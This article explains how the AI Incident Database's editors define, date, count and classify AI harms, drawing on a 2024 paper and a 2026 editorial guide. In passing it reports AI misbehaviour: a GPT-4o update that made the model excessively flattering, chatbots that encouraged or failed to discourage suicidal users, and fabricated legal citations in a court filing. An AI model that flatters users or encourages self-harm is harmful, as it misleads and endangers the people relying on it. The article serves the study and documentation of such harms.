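# Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents: What the AI Incident Database Learned About Defining, Counting and Classifying AI Harms

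## What did the editors study, and what counts as an AI incident?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of events in which AI systems harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Human editors build it from news articles, court filings and other published documents. In September 2024, Kevin Paeth, Daniel Atherton, Nikiforos Pittaras, Heather Frase and Sean McGregor released *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, an account of the decisions that make such a catalogue hard to edit. They published the final version in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large academic AI conference.

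All five authors worked on the AI Incident Database. McGregor launched it and Atherton is its lead editor. Paeth works at the Digital Safety Research Institute, which supports the database, and Frase and Pittaras each helped build one of the two labelling schemes the paper discusses. The paper therefore reports many awkward cases first-hand, but it includes no outside check on how the editors resolved them.

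Governments were writing incident-reporting rules at the time. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires companies to tell national authorities about "serious" incidents. Colorado had passed a law on reporting algorithmic discrimination, and drafts of a national scheme were circulating in the United States. Several companies were also setting up AI incident teams, often with staff from computer security. These governments and companies would face choices that the AIID's editors had been making for years. Paeth and colleagues warned that high-level definitions leave many of those choices to whoever applies them.

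### The database

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk given at a workshop at the US standards agency NIST. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and govern jointly with civil society groups, opened the database to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation chartered for the purpose, now runs it.

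McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, named two models for the database. The first was aviation, where investigators pool their findings on every crash and close call. An aviation "accident" involves death or substantial damage, while an "incident" involves a substantial rise in the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone first. The second was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Others do the analysis. McGregor wanted the same division of labour for AI, partly because the Partnership's members disagreed too much to endorse any single account.

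The database therefore separates reports from incidents. A *report* is a source document, such as a newspaper article, and an *incident ID* is the numbered record that gathers all the reports about one event. In 2020, Incident 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, already had 18 reports, which differed on how far the technology was to blame and how far the people were. McGregor deliberately left incidents untitled then because consensus on titles would have been difficult. Editors now write a title and a summary of about 500 characters for each incident, and Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, call the incident ID "an editorial synthesis". Their guide, dated 1 October 2026, is the second version of the editors' rulebook and much longer than the first.

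When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database held over 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports. By May 2026 McGregor counted 6,173 reports. In August Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, announced 148 new incident IDs in three months, which took the numbering to 1618. This growth doesn't measure how fast AI harm is growing, because it also depends on where editors look. Atherton points out that a cluster of Kosovo cases in that batch came from a decision to work backwards through local coverage there. One editor's searching and judgement shape much of the collection. The AI Incident Database credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and all anonymous contributors together with 156, although anyone can submit a report and Booth (2026), reporting for TIME, described the database as crowd-sourced.

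### How the editors worked, and what they left out

Paeth and colleagues did not draw a sample. They looked for incidents that "stress" the editing rules, asked what made each one difficult, and grouped the difficulties into four themes:

- uncertainty about when an incident began or ended;
- multiplicity, where one system fails many people in much the same way;
- harm to society at large, with no clear harm to any individual;
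- facts that nobody outside the company has, or that nobody can recover at all.

The editors call the grouping tentative, and the themes overlap. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, is an example of both the first and third themes. The paper then discusses the two labelling schemes and how each handles such cases.

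The method suits a paper about rules because a single awkward case is enough to expose a gap in a rule, but the method cannot show how much the gap matters. Paeth and colleagues do not count how many of the 750 incidents raise each difficulty, so a reader cannot tell whether uncertain dates affect one record in ten or half of them. Nor do they explain how they searched for the hard cases. The paper also describes and argues for its fixes without measuring the records before and after.

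### The definition, word by word

Before dating or labeling an incident, an editor has to decide whether it belongs in the database. According to McGregor, the term "incident" was chosen because "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" left out intended harms, "hazard" and "vulnerability" did not sound enough like events, and "crash" and "recall" were too specific. The working definition of an incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system "is implicated".

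Paeth and colleagues illustrate near harm with Incident 8, about Uber's self-driving cars. In December 2016, on the first day the cars carried passengers in San Francisco, a taxi's camera filmed what appeared to be one of them running a red light. Business Insider's *Video shows a self-driving Uber running a red light* described the car rolling through the intersection seconds after the light had changed, as a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk. Uber blamed human error and suspended the person monitoring the car. Two months later, Fortune (2017) relayed a New York Times story that the mapping software had missed at least six red lights. The Times based its story on two anonymous employees and internal documents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 8* groups nine reports and dates the incident to August 2014, more than two years too early.

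Because the definition includes the word *alleged*, the editors don't have to decide who was telling the truth. Uber and its employees gave incompatible accounts, and the record includes both. McGregor and colleagues explained in a 2022 blog post that most decisions depend on whether someone is alleging that an event meets the criteria. This low standard can let in wrong allegations, so under the 2026 guide, editors should revise, reclassify or delete a record if later reporting removes the support for AI's involvement.

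*Harm* includes more than injury. Atherton and McGregor list psychological and financial harm, damage to reputation, interference with civil liberties, and political and environmental damage. As far as the reports show, none of these harms occurred at the San Francisco crossing.

That is why the definition needs *near harm*, which is behaviour that would have caused harm if something outside the AI system had not prevented it. The car did not hit the pedestrian, but it easily could have. The database uses one field for both the harmed and the nearly harmed, so the record for Incident 8 lists Uber's system as having "harmed Pedestrians and Motorists". Anyone who counted victims from that description would include people who were not hurt.

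*Implicated* means that the system played an important part in the chain of events, though it need not have been the only cause or the main one. Uber first told reporters that a human had been driving. If so, the software had no part in the event and the case would not belong in the database. The case qualifies under the employees' account, which contradicted the company's.

### Why the editors added "issues"

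By 2022 the review queue had filled with reports that did not qualify as incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second, more permissive category for them, the *issue*, defined as an alleged AI harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". One example in the blog post was research showing that slight changes to a stop sign could fool machine-learning systems, a weakness nobody had yet exploited on a road. Another was an AI "prosecutor", built by Chinese developers, that could reportedly press charges with 97% accuracy. McGregor and colleagues thought it would inevitably make a harmful error, but none had happened yet. A third was an article about deepfakes in online relationships, which described a risk but no specific case.

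The hardest example in the paper is the facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The AIID had received at least nine reports about it, which the editors held back because they knew of no misidentification. One could object that the system's mere existence harms Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, in which case the incident had already occurred. But Palestinians might also argue that the checkpoint's human operators would still do harm without the cameras, which makes it doubtful that the AI system made the difference. Because the editors could only accept or reject reports, they had to take a side in this argument or keep the reports out altogether. The words "or be detected" are useful here, because misidentifications may well have happened without anyone reporting them.

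McGregor and colleagues had two further arguments for a second tier. The first comes from computer security, which distinguishes a known flaw in server software from the exposure of somebody's data through it. Administrators should not have to wait for a leak before fixing the flaw. The second is that if countries begin to penalise companies that hide incidents, a company could use a category that does not presume an incident to disclose first and argue about the classification later, perhaps with the penalty waived. This second argument is a prediction about how companies will behave, and the paper has no evidence for it from AI.

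### Must the harm have happened?

Other bodies define incidents differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD separates incidents from "AI hazards", which could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is narrower. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues read both definitions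 of an incident as leaving out near misses.

Paeth and colleagues cite a broader alternative from Meunier, Gray and Ricci, who proposed in 2021 to study "algorithmic troubles", or events that provoke anxiety or concern about how an algorithmic system works. Under that definition, the alarm over Uber's car would be enough for the event to qualify, whether or not anyone was in the crosswalk.

So the same red light is an incident under the AIID's definition, most naturally a hazard under the OECD's, not reportable under the EU's, and an algorithmic trouble for anyone who found it worrying. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses.

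The definition of an incident determines what a catalogue collects and, once a legislature adopts it, what a company must report. Differences in definition also make totals hard to compare. In September 2026 the OECD's monitor of AI news listed about 17,600 entries, roughly ten times the AIID's number, but the monitor counts hazards as well as incidents and compiles its entries by automated processing of news. For example, it classes one entry, on the funding of AI-enabled weapons, as a hazard because, according to its AI-generated explanation, "no harm has yet occurred".

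Requiring realised harm makes some sense in a law with penalties, because a death or a wrecked substation is easier to agree on than a close call. But a catalogue meant to prevent repeats should include close calls, because people can learn from them before harm occurs. The AIID's definition is therefore better for its own purpose, provided that editors can tell a close call from an ordinary malfunction.

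### The 2026 test

That is the job of the new guide. Atherton and McGregor break the definition into five questions, and an incident should pass all of them:

1. Did a specific event, or a traceable series of events, take place? A trend or a general risk is not enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may remain unknown.
3. Did that system help to produce the harm, as opposed to merely featuring in the story?
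4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials without speculation?

For example, a collision involving an automated car is an incident, while a paper on a theoretical attack is an issue. A leak of employee data from a company's AI programme is out of scope if it was caused by ordinary faulty access controls rather than an AI component. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline don't count as an incident unless the outage caused consequential damage. Editors may depart from these defaults when applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence.

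The guide explains near harm by comparing two robots. The first behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which is near harm because an outside intervention prevented the injury. The second detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, which is usually not near harm because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. By the same reasoning, a voice-cloning scam counts as near harm when a bank employee stops a victim who is about to transfer money, provided that the sources document the sequence of events.

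The rule keeps the database from filling up with every blocked request and automatic stop. It is also stricter than the aviation practice that inspired the AIID, under which an event counts if the risk of an accident rose substantially, regardless of who or what then lowered it. A robot that has to shut itself down every week would interest a safety engineer, but the AIID would normally not record the shutdowns as incidents.

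The near-harm rule is hard to apply to human supervisors. Atherton and McGregor say human operators can be part of an AI system, but near harm requires an intervention from outside the system. If Uber's safety driver had braked in time, that could have counted as either an outside intervention or a safeguard working as designed. Under the guide's separate advice on automated driving, any unsafe manoeuvre ordinarily counts as an incident, which largely avoids the problem. Incident 8 would qualify on that basis.

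Most of the 2022 examples keep their classification under the guide. The altered stop sign is still an issue, because the guide excludes demonstrations that nobody has exploited. The AI prosecutor would become an incident once it helped to charge an identifiable person wrongly. The doubt about the human operators in the checkpoint reports remains, but the case for counting those reports as an incident is now stronger, because the guide lists interference with civil liberties as a harm and accepts cases in which a system subjects an identifiable group to a consequential classification.

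### Issues and hazards

Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and wrote that they would harmonise the AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards. They were well placed to do so because Paeth and McGregor both belonged to the OECD working group behind the definitions, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology*. Two years later, in the October 2026 guide, the record type is still called an "issue", and "hazard" appears only as an ordinary word in its explanation.

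The AIID's issues do not match the OECD's hazards. The AIID files near harms under incidents and keeps issues for harms that have not happened or come to light. The OECD's hazards would include both. Frase, one of the paper's five authors, has since co-written a reporting proposal that, according to Sidhu and colleagues, builds on the OECD's definition but counts near misses as incidents. If the editors only renamed issues as hazards, the AIID's hazards would be a smaller category than the OECD's. To match the OECD's category, they would also have to move every near-harm record, including Incident 8, out of the incident collection.

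## When does one incident end and another begin?

Once an event qualifies as an incident, an editor has to decide how much of it belongs in one record. Paeth and colleagues discuss uncertain dates, repeated failures and harm to society as separate themes, but all three raise this problem. The editor may not know when an incident started or stopped, whether a second failure is a new incident, or whether a harm spread thinly across society contains any distinct incident. Sidhu and colleagues still listed such questions as open problems in 2026. The October 2026 guide answers some of them.

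### Harm that lasts for years

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Incident 101, is the paper's main example of uncertain timing. The tax authority falsely accused families of fraud, partly because of an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the faulty algorithm entered the decision process, so the incident has no clear start. Its end is also unclear, because families faced severe financial burdens and many children went into foster care, and such harm continues long after the accusations stop.

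The AI Incident Database's Japanese page for the record, *インシデント 101*, dates the incident to 1 September 2018. Several reports on that page describe much earlier harm. Vice wrote that the authorities had wrongly accused 26,000 families since 2013, and Politico described a mother who received a repayment demand in 2012. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the scandal came to public attention in 2018, so the record's date probably marks when the scandal became public rather than when the harm began.

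Atherton and McGregor now give editors an order of preference for the date:

1. the date of the harmful event;
2. in an ongoing episode, the date when harm first occurred;
3. in a series that belongs together, the earliest identifiable event;
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, with a note explaining the choice;
5. the first public report of harm;
6. as a last resort, the publication date of the source that the editor used to set up the record.

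An editor applying this order to Incident 101 would find no single event for the first step. The editor would then use the second step and look for the earliest documented discriminatory decision, which would move the date back to 2012 or 2013, depending on whether an algorithm had any part in the 2012 demand. Someone would still have to find out when the tax authority started using the algorithm.

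Dating incidents by their first harm also affects trends. The Dutch harm took at least five years to become public, so anyone counting 2013's incidents in 2016 would have missed it. Counts for past years will keep rising as old harms become public, and counts for the most recent years will always be too low.

The guide has no comparable rule for when an incident ends. Each record has a single date field, and editors may add later developments in an optional note. This lets editors avoid an argument they probably couldn't settle, but nobody can use the date field to work out how long an incident lasted.

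The editors also had to choose between one record for the whole scandal and one for each Dutch family. One per family would have meant 26,000 records, about sixteen times as many as everything else in the database. With a single record, the scandal counts the same as one car running a red light. The 2026 guide favours the single record. Editors may add a separate record for an event within a larger episode, but only if sources document that event independently and people would find the record useful. A family whose case led to its own investigation might qualify.

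Two of the six reports in Incident 101 are about a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam, which the consulting firm Accenture originally developed. That system had a different deployer and assessed people on a different benefit. The guide calls for a new incident when the actors, system or setting differ, so the Rotterdam reports should probably have their own record.

### Campaigns and the events inside them

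Disinformation campaigns are harder to divide into incidents because they keep changing and cross borders. They consist of many small acts, and journalists often describe them as one long story without detailing any single act.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 585* covers one such campaign, in Latin America. According to the US State Department, Moscow-based companies had local writers compose stories, which AI chatbots then amplified on social media. *Incident 602* is much broader. Its title is about eroding Western support for Ukraine, but the editors' note calls it a "catch-all" for reports that describe Russian AI disinformation in general terms. The editors date it to 2 October 2023, although three of its seven reports appeared in 2022. They kept Incident 585 separate because of its "distinct and interesting nature", which doesn't amount to a general rule for separating incidents.

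By contrast, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 755* covers a single video, a purported deepfake that falsely suggested Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a luxury car. The reporting was specific enough for the event to have its own record, and an editors' note directs readers to Incidents 701 and 968 for the wider campaign. The date is debatable. The record gives 3 July 2024, but according to one of its reports, the story appeared on a French website on 1 July, and the guide's preferred date is when someone first distributed the deepfake.

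The 2026 guide turns this practice into a rule. A campaign can be one incident if the sources present it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. An event within the campaign can also have its own record if its date, victim, location or consequences make it useful on its own. One report may support both records, and editors should link the two records as related incidents. They should not create a record for every post or image.

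Incident 585 fits this rule fairly well, since the record names the companies and people behind the campaign and the region they targeted. Incident 602 fits badly because it collects coverage of many operations in several countries, and the guide recommends separate incidents when operators, targets or periods differ materially. But if editors split it, they would have to discard some coverage or file it as issues, because the articles often lack the detail a separate incident needs.

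The rule makes incidents easier to find but somewhat harder to count. A reader can search for either the Zelenska video or the campaign and find it. But anyone who adds up incident IDs will count the video twice, once as its own incident and once as part of the campaign, unless they check which records the editors have linked.

### Failures that repeat

A widely used AI system can fail many people in the same way, and the AI Incident Database can record such failures in different ways. Three Tesla records each count as one incident, though they differ in scope. Incident 434 covers one crash, an eight-car pileup in San Francisco that left nine people with minor injuries. The driver blamed the car's Full Self-Driving software for braking unexpectedly. Incident 145 covers one kind of mistake, in which Tesla's Autopilot took the Moon for a yellow traffic light. Incident 711 covers an investigation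 by a US regulator that had already linked Autopilot to over a dozen deaths and hundreds of crashes.

Paeth and colleagues explain that editors often have little choice, because reports and investigations group crashes together without the technical details needed to tell them apart. Under the 2026 guide, a regulator's later inquiry counts as an extra report on the original incident, or as a response to it. That works for the guide's own example, a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, but less well for Incident 711, because many of those hundreds of crashes probably have no record that an editor could attach the inquiry to.

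Software that people use at home or at work can repeat its mistakes even more easily. Incident 59 covers gender bias in Google Translate, which could affect anyone who translates a sentence about a nurse or an engineer. Incident 415 covers Facebook's offensive translation for a ceremony marking the Thai king's birthday. Paeth and colleagues add that a language model with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely makes things up.

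McGregor and colleagues had proposed a fix in 2022, the *variant*. A variant had the same causes and AI system as a known incident, and similar harms. If Israeli checkpoint cameras misidentified one Palestinian after another, for example, the first case would be an incident and the later ones would be variants of it. Editors would not have to research and describe each variant from scratch. To keep variants citable, they proposed adding a variant number to the incident number, so the third variant of Incident 59 would be AIID:59.3.

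In their blog post, McGregor and colleagues also hoped that variants would provide large sets of inputs that had led AI systems to cause harm, which developers could use for safety tests. The AI Incident Database accepts variants that nobody has reported elsewhere, which makes them easy to collect but hard to check.

The 2022 definition of a variant required "the same causative factors". The 2026 guide's main definition requires only "substantially similar" ones, and in its section on applying the definition, the causes need only be "similar". The AI system must still be the same. The public incident pages describe a variant as having the same causes, harms and AI system, which is stricter than either version.

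The looser wording is more realistic because editors who work from news reports rarely know the exact cause of a failure, so they could seldom have shown that two failures had the same cause. Another biased translation from Google Translate would now clearly be a variant of Incident 59. Facebook's translation would not be a variant, because both the system and the harm were different. The San Francisco pileup would not be a variant of the Moon case either, because the reports name different Tesla products and describe different errors.

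Requiring the same system may now be the harder condition to apply. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so a system from 2022 may have little in common technically with its 2026 namesake. An editor who relies on the brand name could group failures of quite different software. The guide recommends the weaker label "related incident" when the system is unknown, but it does not say how much a system can change before it counts as a different one. Editors may also record a new incident instead of a variant if grouping would hide differences in actors, places or institutional responses.

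McGregor and colleagues introduced variants partly because they expected generative AI to make the curve of new incidents "soon become vertical". The database had slightly over 400 incidents in December 2022, and its numbering has since reached 1618. That growth is fast but not vertical, though the count also depends on how many records the editors have time to write.

Paeth and colleagues suggest specialised databases as another way to cope with repetition. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, for instance, covers only synthetic media about politics, so its editors can apply expert knowledge to many similar cases.

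### Matching new reports to old incidents

Before creating a new record, an editor has to check whether the database already covers the event. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software that could speed up this search. They used an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, leaving out the issues. Their program converts the title and text of a new report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for every incident and ranks the incidents by how closely they match the report.

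Russo and colleagues trained the models on three quarters of the data and tested them on 475 reports. The best model placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for an older keyword-based method. With titles alone, the best model reached only 77.2%. In a separate experiment, they added the training reports in chronological order, in five batches. Top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% with the first batch to 95.3% with all five. They describe this as consistent improvement, although accuracy fell to 88.3% after the third batch.

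These results are good enough to save editors time, but every report in the test already had a matching incident. The program always returns a ranked list, and Russo and colleagues did not test whether it could recognise when a report describes a new incident, which is the harder part of drawing a boundary. The program learns from the editors' past decisions, including the questionable ones, and would be marked correct for matching a report on Rotterdam's algorithm to the Dutch childcare record. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the program in the editors' actual work.

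### Harm to society without a clear victim

Some harms may be visible only across a large group. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Incident 348, about YouTube's recommendations after the 2020 US presidential election. Researchers asked people how concerned they were about election fraud and had them follow a series of recommended videos. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *YouTube more likely to direct election fraud videos to users already skeptical* that the algorithm recommended an average of 12 videos about election fraud to sceptics and 4 to other participants.

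It isn't clear that this harmed anyone. The recommended videos included some that argued against the fraud claims and some that were neutral. James Bisbee, one of the researchers, told Washington Square News that he did not think the recommendations had radicalised people, but he did see them as evidence that the algorithm had an influence of its own (*YouTube recommends more election fraud videos to skeptics, NYU study finds*, 2022).

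Paeth and colleagues concede that individual harm is uncertain here, but they see considerable danger to society if polarising political discourse counts as a social harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 348* instead names YouTube users sceptical of the election results as the harmed party, although the case for harm to them is weaker than the case for harm to the public. All three reports in the record are about the same study.

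In 2024 the editors' policy was to include such cases, though Paeth and colleagues considered them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. The Dutch scandal is easier to analyse and compare because it brought down a government and harmed identifiable families. Under the 2026 guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular events counts as an issue, as does a statistical disparity until someone can identify the incidents behind it.

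Incident 348 again serves as an illustration. Under the new rule, it would probably be classified as an issue rather than an incident, because the study compares averages and does not identify a person whom the recommendations harmed. To classify it as an incident, an editor would need to show harm beyond the recommendations themselves, and Bisbee's caution makes that difficult. The guide does tell editors to look for a "bounded deployment" and traceable decisions, and an editor could point out that the researchers observed real recommendations to real people on a particular platform, but that would establish only that an event took place. The guide leaves the cleanup of old records to planned projects, so editors do not have to reclassify Incident 348 now.

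The rule narrows the 2024 policy, since statistical evidence alone is now usually not enough to qualify. Atherton and McGregor still accept harm to a "social system", and they have added labels for damage to the public's ability to know what is true. A documented influence campaign can therefore qualify without a named victim.

This rule makes sense because a study can cover any number of people over any period, so a record based on one has no natural size. But the rule works badly for harms that only statistics can reveal. A job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm may never learn that it treated other applicants differently. If researchers find the bias but cannot name the applicants, the editors would have to file it as an issue, even though the harm has occurred. An editor could make an exception, but a separate category for measured group harms would describe these cases better.

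### What the boundaries do to statistics

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-authored, shows how much these choices can matter. It set out to count the conversations in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and estimated how many harms each entry represented.

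| Database and year | Matching entries | What the entries represented |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, 2024 | 2 | 2 harms |
| AIID, 2025 | 12 | 10,014 to 110,025 harms |
| OECD monitor, 2024 | 8 | 1 individual case |
| OECD monitor, 2025 | 77 | 3 individual cases, with 4 harms |

AIID entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold. Two entries account for almost all of the increase in estimated harms. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. The remaining ten entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association.

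While one entry in the other database could stand for thousands of harms, the OECD's monitor could have many entries for a single harm. Many of its 77 entries for 2025 covered the same events or discussed the problem in general. After Mengesha and colleagues removed the duplicates and composite stories, only three individual cases remained.

Under the 2026 guide, editors would probably file the safety tests, the warning and the two large composite entries as issues, which would leave six incidents in 2025 against two in 2024. These counts would be more consistent and easier to compare, but they are poor evidence of how common the harm is. Using OpenAI's usage figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimate that about 2.4 million of these went badly in 2024 and 4 million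 in 2025, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third. These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in them.

No boundary rule could make a count of news-based records match a problem on that scale. But a rule can at least keep a composite entry from counting the same as a single death. Mengesha and colleagues do this by estimating a range for the number of harms in each entry before adding the entries up. The fields editors fill in for each incident under the 2026 guide do not include such an estimate.

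## What can editors record when the facts, the cause or the responsible party are unknown?

Editors sometimes lack facts that better rules for dates and boundaries can't supply. Paeth and colleagues' fourth theme is *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning that an editor cannot find out whether something about an incident is true. The missing fact might be which version of a model was running, how a company had set it up, or how many people it harmed.

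### Facts that outsiders lack and facts that nobody has

Paeth and colleagues separate facts that are *unavailable* from facts that are *unattainable*. An unavailable fact is one the editor can't access, although the company that runs the system may know it. Such gaps are common in a database built from public documents. An unattainable fact is one nobody can recover. The company may never have logged what the system did, or someone may have destroyed or corrupted the logs. Customers may also have altered the system or connected it to other software, so even its developer doesn't know what was running.

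In Incident 123, an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes a spokesperson for the developer, who replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. If the hospital had done so, the developer's records would describe a different model from the one that made the errors.

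Paeth and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting would reduce the gaps but not eliminate them. A law can make a company disclose what it knows, but not what it never recorded or has lost. They add that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or computer security.

Two later findings support them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that OpenAI had all the records, yet could only suggest that several changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales". Companies also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

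However, a law can also affect which facts become unattainable, because many are lost only when nobody is required to keep a record of them. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic stored users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If an editor hears about a harmful conversation six weeks later, the record may already have been deleted. If the law required companies to keep logs for longer, the facts would be unavailable rather than unattainable, and an investigator could still ask for them.

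### Did the AI system cause the harm?

Paeth and colleagues list causation among the things that nobody can know for certain. Saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm would not have happened without the system's behaviour, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Atherton and McGregor turn this into a question an editor can answer from a news report. The editor imagines the event without whatever the system did, failed to do or had permission to do, and asks whether the harm would probably still have happened "in substantially the same way". If so, the system is not implicated. The word "probably" means the editor can make a reasonable judgement without proof.

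Incident 255 concerns a Black man in Chicago who spent nearly a year in custody over a murder he did not commit. Prosecutors relied on audio from ShotSpotter, a product that uses AI to locate gunfire, and later dropped the case for lack of evidence. Nobody can be sure prosecutors would have released him sooner without the audio. But since the remaining evidence was too weak for a trial, an editor can reasonably conclude that the system contributed to his detention.

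Whether AI made a difference can depend on how the editor describes the harm. In Incident 446, two Canadians paid supposed legal fees to a caller who used a synthetic copy of their son's voice. A skilled fraudster might have taken their money without AI. If the harm is "they lost money", the AI may have made no difference, but if it is "they lost money to someone who sounded like their son", it clearly did. The words "in substantially the same way" favour the second description. That suits a catalogue of how AI is involved in harm, but it makes a record in the database weak evidence that AI increased the total amount of fraud.

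Atherton and McGregor warn that calling a system "implicated" does not mean that it was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. The voice-cloning tool in the Canadian case, for example, may have worked exactly as its developer intended. Developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users can share responsibility.

### Naming the companies and people involved

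Every incident has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the implicated systems. The developer built or supplied the technology, and the deployer used it in the event. All four fields use the same list of names, so an editor could easily enter ChatGPT as a developer by mistake. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to put products under implicated systems and their makers under developers.

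Editors must not guess the developer. A tool's visual style, its popularity or the clients of the law firm that used it are not grounds for inferring that it came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Guesses based on popularity would be particularly damaging to the statistics, because editors would attribute most of the unexplained incidents to the market leader, and researchers might then mistake its market share for a poor safety record.

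When a name is missing, editors should enter a role that the sources support, such as "scammers" or "chatbot developers", instead of "Unknown". If even the role is uncertain, they should not enter a specific name. Richards and colleagues analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found that both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9.4% of them. About 80% of those cases involved deepfakes, many of which people had shared anonymously on social media.

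Role labels make such cases easier to find, since a search for "scammers" returns more useful results than a search for "Unknown". But they make missing names slightly harder to count. Editors also add broad labels next to known names, so a researcher has to check whether "chatbot developers" appears alongside a company's name or in place of one.

The wording of the title depends on the evidence:

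| What the sources provide | How the editor writes it |
|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | Use "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| An admission that the event happened | State the event directly, but stay cautious about disputed causes or harm |
| A formal finding by a court or regulator | State the finding and, where useful, name the body that made it |
| A settlement without an admission | Continue to call the wrongdoing alleged |
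| A dispute over whether AI made something | Attribute the judgement to whoever made it |

Editors can easily misread a settlement, because a large payment can look like an admission of fault. They should also be careful with software meant to detect AI-generated media, since its result alone may not justify stating as fact that a video is fake.

### A court filing, field by field

Atherton and McGregor take several of their examples from an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which contained AI-generated legal errors. Suppose that the errors in such a motion include invented citations and that no source names the tool. An editor could complete the record like this:

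| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | The day the firm filed the motion |
| Alleged developer | "Generative AI developers", with no company named |
| Alleged deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP; "law firms" |
| Alleged harmed parties | The bankruptcy court; "courts"; the parties in the case; "parties to legal proceedings" |
| Implicated systems | "Generative AI systems"; "AI-assisted legal drafting systems" |
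| Editor's note | Who attributed the errors to AI, and that nobody has publicly identified the model or developer |

The motion became an incident when the firm filed it. If a colleague had caught the errors in a private draft, the case would normally have been a product error or an issue. The filing passes the causal test because the invented citations probably would not have been in the motion without the tool. They also would not have reached the court if the lawyers had checked them, so the record can implicate the software without excusing the firm.

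The wording of an incident's title depends on the evidence that AI was involved. If a law firm admits that AI caused errors in its motion, the editor can write that the motion contained AI-generated errors. If only the opposing lawyers suspect AI, the editor needs to add a word such as "allegedly", because people can also get citations wrong without AI.

### How far the new rules go

In 2024 Paeth and colleagues admitted that the core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty. The definition of an incident already included the words "alleged" and "implicated", but they otherwise left uncertainty to people who used the data and to the separate labelling schemes. One of those schemes marks each label as known or potential. The 2026 guide gives editors a causal test, a scale of wording, substitutes for missing names and a standard note for uncertain AI involvement. Some of this was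 probably already established practice, because Atherton and McGregor list cautious attribution among their existing preferences.

These rules help editors record uncertainty more honestly, but it is still hard to analyse. It appears in words such as "reportedly" and in optional notes, so researchers can't easily filter for incidents with disputed causes. The fields also don't distinguish a developer who may still be identified from one who no longer can be. A simple status field would help editors decide which old records to check again.

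### Will governments supply the missing facts?

Paeth and colleagues cited two new laws as signs that incident reporting was becoming compulsory. Neither has yet produced much for the database's editors.

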